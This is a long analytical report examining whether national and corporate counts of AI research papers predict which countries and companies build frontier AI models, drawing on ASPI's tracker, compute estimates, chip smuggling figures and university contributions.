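AI patents cover far more than language models. One of Stanford HAI's examples is a 2022 Chinese patent on dividing computing resources among services in a computer cluster. Developers of language models also gain little from patenting. Google has patents on parts of the transformer, but nobody pays Google to use it, as the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla points out in 科学网's *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026), a Chinese news report on AI companies' publications.

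Papers at the leading AI conferences are closer to the work of frontier developers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 12,026 papers in 2024 at five of them: AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS. That is up from 1,206 in 2014, when IJCAI did not meet, but is less than 5% of the AI Index's total for 2024. Counting only these papers would exclude much minor work, because reviewers at these conferences reject most submissions. The study gives only world totals, so it does not show which country leads in papers at these conferences.

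### The Critical Technology Tracker

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, designed its count as a forward-looking measure. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. The US State Department and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation concerned with technology and national security, funded the work. The tracker now covers 74 technologies, from machine learning to submarine propulsion.

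According to ASPI's *Methodology*, researchers search the Web of Science database for papers on each technology and keep the most-cited 10% from each year. They divide the credit for each paper equally among its authors. If a paper has five authors, each gets 20%, and an author who lists two institutions passes 10% to each. Each country's total is the sum of its credits over five years.

ASPI also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a technology. It rates the risk as high if the leading country has both at least three times as much highly cited research as the next country and at least eight of the world's top ten institutions in the field. If the leading country has 3.5 times as much research but only four of the top ten institutions, ASPI rates the risk as low.

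*ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026), an article on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, reports that China led research in 69 of the 74 technologies for 2021 to 2025, up from 66 for 2020 to 2024. One of the three it gained was natural language processing, the field closest to large language models. Machine learning's monopoly risk rating rose to high. Generative AI already had a high rating when ASPI added it to the tracker in December 2025, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025). By this measure, Chinese institutions have a large lead in generative AI research, even though American companies build the best generative models.

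ASPI's *Our Reports* explains that its tracker treats highly cited research as an early sign of what a country intends to do and may later be able to do, not as a measure of where it stands now. Technological strength, it argues, depends on knowledge, skilled people and good institutions, which take many years of steady investment to build. Research comes at the start of a technology's life, so strength in research should appear before strength in products.

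ASPI's main example in AI is DeepSeek, whose model caused a sharp fall in American technology shares in January 2025. The Strategist's *Could've seen it coming* argued that the tracker had made such an advance foreseeable. China had passed the United States in highly cited machine learning papers in 2017, and from 2019 to 2023 it produced 36.5% of them, compared with 15.4% for the United States. Tsinghua University, where several of DeepSeek's key researchers had studied, ranked second worldwide in the field. The article also pointed to solar cells, electric cars and smartphones, where Western companies lost early leads.

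Johnston and Zegart's findings about DeepSeek's staff support the argument about people. The figures for natural language processing were a weaker sign of DeepSeek's success, because the United States had 24.8% of highly cited papers from 2019 to 2023 and China had 24.1%, and Google was the top institution. DeepSeek is also a single case that ASPI chose after it had succeeded, so it is weak evidence that research counts can forecast anything.

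ASPI's choice of technologies may also favour China. In *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* (2025), a *Nature* news story, Wang Yanbo, a science-policy researcher at the University of Hong Kong, says China is more likely to lead in new fields, on which it has concentrated, than in established ones such as semiconductor chips. This objection applies more to the headline figure of 69 out of 74 than to the results for AI.

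The tracker's data on researchers show a different pattern from its data on papers. Across all 74 technologies, the United States employs the largest share of the researchers who wrote the most-cited 1% of papers, and of those who wrote the most-cited 10%. These data come from career profiles that researchers fill in themselves. Many researchers have no profile, so the data could be less complete for some countries than for others. ASPI plans to add patent data, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, because it regards patents as the next stage in a technology's life.

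### Most AI papers are not about language models

About 53,000 of the AI Index's 258,000 papers for 2024 have the label "natural language processing", and 34,000 have the label "generative AI". Even if no paper had both labels, they would cover only 34% of the total. Computer vision alone has 118,000. (Stanford HAI puts natural language processing at 10%, but that is its share of all the labels, and most papers have more than one.)

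At least two-thirds of AI papers therefore have neither of the labels closest to language models. Some of these papers still help developers of language models, for example by describing a better training algorithm. But many papers on natural language processing are about narrow tasks, and many on generative AI are about images.

A frontier developer's papers barely change totals this large. China's 17.8% share for 2024 comes to at least 46,000 papers, and the DeepSeek papers that Johnston and Zegart studied would add seven.

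In 2024, academia produced 68.1% of papers whose authors have a known affiliation, government institutions 12.4% and industry 11.5%. Industry's share is about a quarter in the United States and 18% in China. Since industry builds more than nine in ten notable models, a national count of papers mostly measures the output of organisations that build few of them.

### How much leading companies publish

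Of the 100 most-cited AI papers from each year, industry produced 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only six in 2024. The six must be papers that companies wrote without outside partners, because Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft to five. Companies still help to write influential papers, but more often with universities or other institutions.

Stanford HAI also charts 15 of the organisations behind the most-cited papers of 2021 to 2024. They include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Tencent and Baidu, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

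John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford University, and colleagues examined younger companies in a 2026 preprint. 科学网 reports that they searched for papers with a first or corresponding author employed by any of the 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. They found 2,077 papers, including 688 preprints, and more than half of the companies had none. Together the companies accounted for about 0.1% of all AI papers published in 2025.

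The top 5% of the companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, only eight of about 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The study leaves out Google, Meta and other listed companies, which have published more. It also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which many developers now use to present their models, so it measures how little these companies use scientific publishing rather than how much they disclose overall.

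Google has been publishing less too. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares 1,272 generative AI papers from leading companies with 3,140 from American universities, all from between January 2020 and March 2025. Leaving Meta aside, Google DeepMind's output fell the most, in both number and proportion.

A developer can also publish a long report on a new model without revealing how to build it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training duration for several of their largest models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, but Stanford HAI reports that companies have since become less open.

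Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models could publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets.

Companies have good commercial reasons for this. In 科学网's report, Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, says that drug companies, unlike them, can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent.

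Some results never become papers. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?*, notes that Alpöge announced it in a tweet rather than a preprint. A database of papers would not have counted the result at that point.

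Company secrecy barely changes national paper counts. If the 317 companies in Ioannidis's study had published ten times as much in 2025, they would still have written only about 1% of the year's AI papers. But the papers companies withhold are the ones that would reveal the most about how to build a frontier model.

When an American company hires a productive professor from an American university, the country's research count is likely to fall even as one of its developers gets stronger. Jurowetzki and colleagues, cited by Hung, found that deep learning specialists and highly cited academics were the most likely to move to technology companies. After moving, they wrote papers that were less original and attracted fewer citations.

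## Do research counts predict which country builds the best models?

In 2019, Cady and Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI projected in *China May Overtake US in AI Research* that China would pass the United States in the most-cited 50% of AI papers that year, in the most-cited 10% in 2020 and in the most-cited 1% by 2025. They were roughly right about the papers, but the best models still come from the United States, which has produced every model at the ECI frontier since 2023.

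### How the 2019 forecast turned out

Cady and Etzioni ranked more than two million AI papers, published up to the end of 2018, by citations within each year. They counted a paper as American if any author's institution had a website ending in .edu or .com. They counted it as Chinese if an institution had a .cn or .hk address or a recognisably Chinese name, or if the paper was in Chinese. This rule misclassified Alibaba as American because its website ends in .com, but fewer than 2% of Chinese papers had any .com affiliation. In 2018 the United States had 29% of the most-cited 10% of papers, down from 47% in 1982, and China had 26.5%. They then fitted a straight line to each country's last five years to estimate when the lines would cross.

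The evidence on the top 10% is mixed. ASPI's count, which uses a different database and covers only machine learning, has China passing the United States in 2017, three years ahead of the forecast. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a May 2021 update from the institute that made the forecast. The update's title, *China is closing in on the US in AI research*, suggests that China had not yet passed the United States on the institute's measure.

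Nobody seems to have published a count of the top 1% of papers for 2025, but it can be estimated from other counts. China had about 3.5 times as many papers as the United States in the top quarter in 2025, according to Hung, and 2.4 times as many in the top 10% of machine learning papers from 2019 to 2023, according to ASPI. It had 0.9 times as many in the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, which are about 0.04% of that year's total. The top 1% lies between the last two groups, and interpolating gives China a lead of around 1.5 to 1. This estimate is rough because the counts use different databases and rules for credit, but the forecast for 2025 was probably right.

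Even among the top 100, China would have been ahead in 2025 if the American lead had fallen again as much as it did from 2023 to 2024.

Etzioni, then the institute's chief executive, told GeekWire that citations are a lagging indicator because other researchers have to read a paper and publish their own before citing it. If so, Chinese research was already stronger in 2018 than the counts suggested, and its effect on models should have appeared sooner. But American developers set all seven ECI records in 2025.

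This counts against using papers to forecast models, but not against Cady and Etzioni's forecast, which covered only papers. Research may take longer than this to pay off, and China may lead in models around 2030, but a predictor with an unknown delay of ten years or more is little help in forecasting who will lead next year.

### Notable models per thousand papers

The United States released 50 notable models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5, according to Stanford HAI. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom released one each. A later revision to 59 for the United States and 35 for China barely changes the ratio between them.

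Dividing these numbers by the number of AI papers each region published the year before gives a crude measure of how often research activity and model building occur together.

| | AI papers, 2024 | Notable models, 2025 | Models per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18,800 | 50 | 2.7 |
| China | 45,800 | 30 | 0.65 |
| Europe | 28,500 | 2 | 0.07 |
| India | 19,500 | none listed | – |

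On these figures, the United States produced about four times as many notable models per paper as China, and nearly 40 times as many as Europe. If paper counts were a good predictor of model counts, these rates would be similar.

The calculation has serious weaknesses. About two in five papers have no known country. If they came from each region in the same proportions as the others, every rate in the table would fall by about 40%, though the ratios between them would stay the same. Europe's rate depends on two models, so one more release would raise it by half. Epoch AI's curators may also know American models better than others.

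The biggest problem is that universities write most of the papers while companies build most of the models. Counting only industry papers, which made up about 25% of American AI papers and 18% of Chinese ones, roughly corrects for this. The United States then has about 11 notable models per thousand industry papers and China has 3.6. The American rate is still about three times as high, so the different mix of universities and companies explains only part of the gap.

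### How far behind are Chinese models?

A country can release many notable models without having the best one, so the capability gap between countries' best models is a better test. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023. But Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index, described the gap as effectively closed by March 2026.

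Stanford HAI used Arena's ratings, which show that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost closed for everyday requests by 2026. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000 (Fortune, 2026). In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led China's Dola-Seed 2.0 by only 39 points. Under Arena's formula, voters would have preferred the American model at least 85% of the time in 2023 and about 56% in 2026.

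News reports often give the 39-point lead as 2.7%, but the percentage means very little because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the lead to 1.6% without changing any predicted votes. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford HAI's figure from March was lower.

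The gap is larger on harder tasks. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The choice of tests explains the difference. V4 Pro scored within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests, but both models got nearly everything right, so those contests could not show which was better. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles, also private, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

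CAISI has a stake in the result, since part of its job is to help maintain American leadership in AI. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and its figure of eight months agrees with the ECI's figure for DeepSeek's next model, V4 Flash 0731.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 restarted the argument in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of web page design and coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, wrote that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

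The analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, worked out the gap on two indexes. On Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 scored above Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and below Fable 5, which was 37 days old. That makes it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the ECI, its preliminary score fell between those of two older OpenAI models, which makes it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. (Epoch AI later raised the score slightly, to 157, and the gap became about four months.)

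The two indexes give different results because they emphasize different tasks. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index at the time. The ECI gives more credit for success on difficult benchmarks, including advanced mathematics, where Kimi K3 was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

Kimi K3 was also much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so about 20 times.

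| Chinese model | Date | Measure | Gap to American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dola-Seed 2.0 | March 2026 | Arena votes | 39 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | DeepSeek's own tests | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | ECI | about 4 months |

The ECI and CAISI figures are the most relevant to who builds the most capable model, and they suggest a gap of four to eight months in mid-2026.

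Those figures measure how long ago an American model first had the capability that a Chinese model has now. Matching today's best American model can take a Chinese developer much longer. scaling01 calculated that Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 ECI points a year. At that rate, it would take about 15 months to go from Kimi K3's score of 157 to Claude Fable 5.2's 174, reaching it in October 2027, 11 months after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The trend line is based on only a few models, so the date could easily be off by several months.

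The most recent comparisons are just as mixed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that Moonshot's newer model had matched an American closed model within 93 days on one index but was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that the gap could reach nine months.

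### Compute as a national predictor

China leads the United States in papers but is far behind in chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity had fallen to just over 5% by the end of 2025, less than the share owned by any one of the largest American cloud companies.

The estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* separately estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The world total was about 20 million, so Chinese companies had legally bought about a million. Adding the smuggled chips raises China's share to about 8%, with a range of roughly 6% to 13%.

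Other measures give similar results. The 10% share that Bogaart and colleagues reported for China since 2022 includes chips made there. Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large computing clusters put China's share at 15% and the United States' share at about three-quarters.

If the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, as Bogaart and colleagues' figures imply, the catch-up formula used earlier for individual developers gives a rough prediction of the capability gap. At Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate of algorithmic progress, and with no growth in China's own compute, the delay would be

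log(7) / log(6) = 1.09 years, or 13 months

If Chinese developers also increase their training compute fourfold each year, they need only

log(7) / log(24) = 0.61 years, or about 7 months

This matches the average gap that Epoch AI found, but the match is partly luck, because the other estimates of algorithmic progress give delays of four to nine months on the same assumptions. A national total is also a poor guide to how many chips any one developer can use for training. Still, compute predicts the right leader and roughly the right gap, while paper counts predict the wrong leader.

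The comparison may understate how well research counts predict model quality, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese researchers might have built the best models by now if they could have bought as many chips as they wanted, though nobody can test that. But a forecaster has to predict what will happen under the export controls, and so far under them chips have mattered more than papers.

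### Ways around the chip shortage

China's own chips won't close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. This share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory. One of Huawei's flagship data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

Smuggling helps more, though estimates of how much differ. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Exporters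 hiding shipments would produce such a gap, though errors in the records could explain some of it.

Even the high estimate of 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents is less than a third of what Google alone owned. Smuggling can therefore supply one or two Chinese developers with enough chips for large training runs, but it can't bring China's total close to America's.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which Epoch AI's ownership figures don't include. This gap matters for forecasting because even OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips. A Chinese developer with a large contract abroad could have much more computing power than the national share suggests.

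The Chinese government limits imports too. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory. If Beijing let the stored chips in, they would add more than half to the computing capacity that Chinese companies had bought legally by the end of 2025. A policy change in Washington or Beijing could alter China's position faster than any trend in its research.

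### What DeepSeek did with few chips

Chinese developers have done better than their share of the world's chips would predict if compute were all that mattered. DeepSeek-V3, for example, nearly matched GPT-4.5 with about a hundredth of the training compute. Epoch AI estimates that five leading Chinese models of 2025, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, were trained with between 4 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than the 2.1 × 10²⁵ it estimates for the original GPT-4. Four of the five have ECI scores, which are 14 to 20 points higher than GPT-4's.

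Part of the saving comes from a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for any one token, so training it takes less than a tenth of the compute needed for a model of the same size that uses all its parameters. DeepSeek uses the same kind of design. Its research team trained largely in China, which makes it a good example of what a strong national research base can achieve.

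Customers also benefit from the savings. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in capability and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

DeepSeek has kept pace with the frontier without narrowing the gap. V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6 on the ECI, which OpenAI had reached seven and a half months earlier. V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026, and V4 Flash 0731 was eight months behind in July. American developers are also improving their methods, and they have many more chips to use them on.

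Some of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's progress may also come from American models. Anthropic has reported several times that Chinese laboratories were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. scaling01 suggests this practice as one possible reason that Chinese developers, despite having less compute and data, began to improve faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index between August and October 2025. But catching up is easier than leading, and developers may have trained their models for the tasks in that index.

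The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that copying could also explain Kimi K3's poor hacking results. A model that learns from another's answers learns least about tasks the other model refuses, and American developers' safeguards block many hacking tasks. If copying matters a lot, China's small capability gap is partly a product of American compute and is weaker evidence about Chinese research. No public evidence shows how large the effect is.

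### Research counts and close followers

The best argument for research counts is that they predict which countries can follow the leader closely. A country that publishes a lot trains many people its companies can later hire. Those people can quickly understand and reproduce foreign discoveries, which is most of what a follower has to do.

China fits this description well. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019. Its revenue was only $105 million in 2025, yet its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026, according to CAISI (2026). Z.ai had little money compared with OpenAI or Anthropic, so its staff's skill must have made up for some of the difference. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that more and more Chinese companies were building models at the domestic frontier. Five of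 the ten followers in the August 2026 ranking were Chinese. A factor all those companies share, such as a large supply of trained researchers, is a more natural explanation than one exceptional founder.

The regional figures give some support to the argument that research counts predict followers but not leaders. If the United States is left out, China ranks first, Europe second and India third by both papers and notable models. With the United States included, the rank correlation is −0.2, because the United States has the fewest papers and the most models. Three or four regions are far too few to prove the argument.

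Individual countries fit the argument less well. India published slightly more AI papers than the United States in 2024, including several of that year's 100 most-cited. But Stanford HAI lists no notable Indian model for 2025, and none of the ten followers is Indian.

South Korea is not among the ten leading countries for highly cited papers in 2024, but it had the third-highest number of notable models in 2025, with five. LG AI Research, which belongs to one of the country's largest companies, built four of them. South Korea leads the world in AI patents per person, so a patent count would have predicted this result better than a paper count. However, none of its developers is among the ten followers, so its notable models have not brought it close to the frontier.

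The United Kingdom's result depends on which country is credited with Google DeepMind's models. The United Kingdom had only one notable model in 2025, so Stanford HAI must have credited nearly all of Google's 12 to the United States. With those models, the United Kingdom would have ranked third in the world. British research helped to produce a frontier developer, but a forecaster could not have predicted from counts of British papers which country would be credited with that developer's models.

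Among these countries, only China combines a large research base with substantial computing power and several companies willing to spend heavily on language models. India has the researchers but lacks the chips and the companies. Germany, Japan and France used to be strong in scientific supercomputing but now have only a marginal share of the world's AI clusters, according to Epoch AI. A high research count is therefore most useful for choosing between the two countries that currently have the chips.

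### Company publication rankings

A forecaster choosing companies from ASPI's ranking for natural language processing, which Google topped, would have picked one of today's three leading developers. Other publication data are less helpful. The table compares the companies behind the most-cited papers of 2024, according to Stanford HAI, with the leading developers of 2026.

| Company | Papers in the top 100, 2024 | Standing in 2026 |
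|---|---|---|
| Google | 7 | ECI of 166 in October |
| Microsoft | 5 | not among the ten followers in August |
| Tencent | 5 | not among the ten followers in August |
| Amazon | 4 | not among the ten followers in August |
| Baidu | 3 | not among the ten followers in August |
| OpenAI | not among the 15 organisations listed | ECI of 169 in September |
| Anthropic | not among the 15 organisations listed | ECI record of 174 in November |

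Four of the five companies that published the most influential papers have no model near the frontier, and the two companies with the best models aren't on that list. The ranking is no better at predicting which Chinese companies build the best models. It ranks Tencent and Baidu highly, but the strongest Chinese models of 2026 came from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Counting the notable models a company has already built is a little more accurate. Between 2014 and 2025 Google built 191, Meta 86 and OpenAI 59, and two of these top three are now at the frontier. But Anthropic built only 13, fewer than Microsoft, Nvidia or Alibaba. New companies have short records, so forecasts based on any kind of past output tend to miss them.

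Microsoft and Amazon had plenty of both chips and papers, but neither has released models as good as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing power from them. Google is the only company that ranked near the top for papers and is one of today's leaders. It also owns the most chips, so its success is not evidence that the papers mattered.

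## What do universities contribute to frontier models?

Academics write roughly two-thirds of AI papers, but academia built only one of the 95 notable models of 2025 on its own. In the early 2010s, universities built most of the largest models.

### How universities lost the lead

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers 650 notable models of all kinds. It defines a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its period. Academic laboratories built around 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies working without academic partners built about 81%.

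Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. The largest model of this general type from an academic-led team, ProtT5-XXL, was trained on protein sequences rather than ordinary text. Its team had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States but used less than 1% as much compute as the largest industry model.

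Money explains much of this. Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* reports that US government agencies outside the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research in 2021. Google spent the same amount on DeepMind alone in 2019. Large training runs also need engineers who can split a model across thousands of chips and fix the resulting failures. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that universities rarely employ such engineers, because PhD students mostly work alone or in small teams.

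AI researchers have followed computing resources into industry. Eastwood reports that Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that roughly 70% of people with a PhD in AI now take jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Companies' hiring of AI faculty has risen eightfold since 2006. Ahmed worries that this leaves fewer academics to train the next generation of researchers, which would eventually hurt the companies too.

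Many of those who stayed began to study models that companies had built. Google released a language model called BERT in 2018, and by 2021 about 3% of the papers at the NeurIPS conference examined or experimented with it.

### A frontier training run on university hardware

*$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a survey from April 2024, found that a typical academic AI researcher can use four GPUs (the type of chip that includes the H100) for days at a time. About 17% of respondents ran pretraining experiments on models with fewer than a billion parameters. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) report that 85% of academics in a 2024 survey had no budget for cloud computing.

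The hardware reported in published papers is similarly modest. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted hardware details from 13,921 papers at three language-processing conferences. Among papers from 2025 with usable details, the median set-up had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations a second, equal to four of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Only 11.7% of those that gave a number of GPUs used nine or more. These figures include papers from companies, so the academic median is probably lower.

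The table shows how long each machine would need for a training run of GPT-5's estimated size, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at 40% of its peak speed. Alps is Switzerland's national supercomputer, and JUPITER is a European one in Germany. Both use Nvidia chips roughly equal to an H100.

| Hardware | Time for one run |
|---|---|
| Four A100s | about 4,200 years |
| Four H100s | about 1,300 years |
| All of Alps (about 10,750 chips) | 6 months |
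| All of JUPITER (about 24,000 chips) | 11 weeks |
| OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 (1.74 million H100-equivalents) | 26 hours |

The last row is hypothetical, since OpenAI's chips are in many places and also serve customers. A few public machines in the table are large enough for a frontier-sized run, but they could not easily support the research behind one. OpenAI had roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for developing models, over 80 times as many as Alps, which hundreds of other scientific projects also need to use.

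University budgets are far too small to rent the chips needed to train a frontier model. Allen and Taufer report that American computing departments at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million on research in the latest year. That is about half of the $90 million it would cost to rent chips for one training run of GPT-5's size, excluding experiments. Spending at the 25th percentile has barely grown.

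### Where the ideas come from

Universities could still matter a great deal if companies build on their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much computing it takes to develop such ideas. Barnett used the published descriptions of Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors to list 36 pretraining innovations that the developers had used. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model for the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

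The transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Four H100s could repeat all of those experiments in about seven hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training. Most of these do the same mathematics faster, so their inventors only had to show that the method ran well, though this sometimes took hundreds of chips. Barnett calculates that about half of the innovations would have been possible with eight H100s. Four would have been enough for 12 of the 23 innovations whose hardware Barnett could establish.

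Barnett's list classifies seven of the 36 (19%) as academic. The table gives their cost, assuming an H100 performs 1,000 trillion operations a second.

| Academic innovation | Year | Purpose | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | 2014 | divides work within a chip | negligible | under 0.01 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | cuts text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
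| AdamW | 2017 | adjusts parameters during training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | keeps values inside the model stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | reduces traffic to and from memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Context parallelism | 2023 | splits long texts across chips | 9.7 × 10²⁰ | 400 |
| Annealing on high-quality data | 2024 | saves the best data for the end of training | 1.3 × 10²³ | unknown |

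Universities produced four of the ten innovations from before 2020 but only three of the 26 since then. The later innovations also required far more compute. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 would each have taken over a year on four H100s. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the number of operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, Barnett expects the median innovation of 2028 to need around 1,000 H100s.

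Each innovation has only one label, which hides joint work. LLM.int8(), a way of running models with less memory, counts as industry because Meta researchers took part, although its first author was a PhD student at the University of Washington. The 2024 data paper counts as academic, but some of its authors worked for Apple and the Toyota Research Institute. Developers also tend to cite their own inventions. Five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, and excluding them raises the academic share of the list to 23%.

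An older study, *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), also found that most of the ideas came from companies. It traced the innovations behind the ten largest publicly documented language models of mid-2023 and attributed most of those innovations to Google, OpenAI and Meta. The ten models used Google's innovations about three times as often as OpenAI's. The study compared only companies, so it gives no figure for universities.

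Barnett's list leaves out post-training, where small-scale research may contribute more. In 2023, Stanford University researchers introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested it on models with up to six billion parameters, and Meta used it the next year for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion.

The compute figures in Barnett's list are a poor guide to the minimum an inventor needs. They omit failed experiments, so they understate the compute that invention takes. They also reflect what researchers with plenty of chips chose to use, and a team with fewer chips might have managed with less. The scale-dependent methods that Davidson describes also pose a problem for universities, because an academic team could invent one, see only a tiny gain at small scale, and drop it.

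### From Tsinghua University to Z.ai

Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that Chinese research organisations built a notable share of the large models developed outside industry. They attribute this to government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which gave researchers unusually large amounts of money and computing power. Z.ai grew out of this system.

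The founders of Z.ai, originally Zhipu AI, came from a research group at Tsinghua University. In 2021 the group and co-authors at BAAI published GLM, a method of training language models by having them fill in missing stretches of text. Z.ai still uses the name GLM for its models.

In 2022 Tsinghua and Z.ai released GLM-130B, which had 130 billion parameters and was trained on about 400 billion tokens. The usual rule for estimating pretraining compute gives 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as for OpenAI's GPT-3 two years earlier. Training took about two months on 96 servers with eight A100s each. Four A100s would have needed about 32 years. Even at this early stage, Z.ai supplied the computing, while Tsinghua contributed the method and many of the people.

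By June 2026, Z.ai's best model, GLM-5.2, was about seven months behind the frontier. A forecaster who looked only at university models would have missed it, because a model that Z.ai releases alone is classified as purely industry, regardless of where its staff were educated.

Joint projects cause the opposite problem. Tsinghua had four notable models in 2025, but academia alone built only one that year, so at least three of Tsinghua's must have had partners from outside academia. Universities built 1% of the year's notable models alone, or 6% if the five joint projects with industry are included. The 6% figure is a better measure of how often academics take part, but the 1% figure better reflects what universities can do with their own resources.

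### Public computing and publicly funded models

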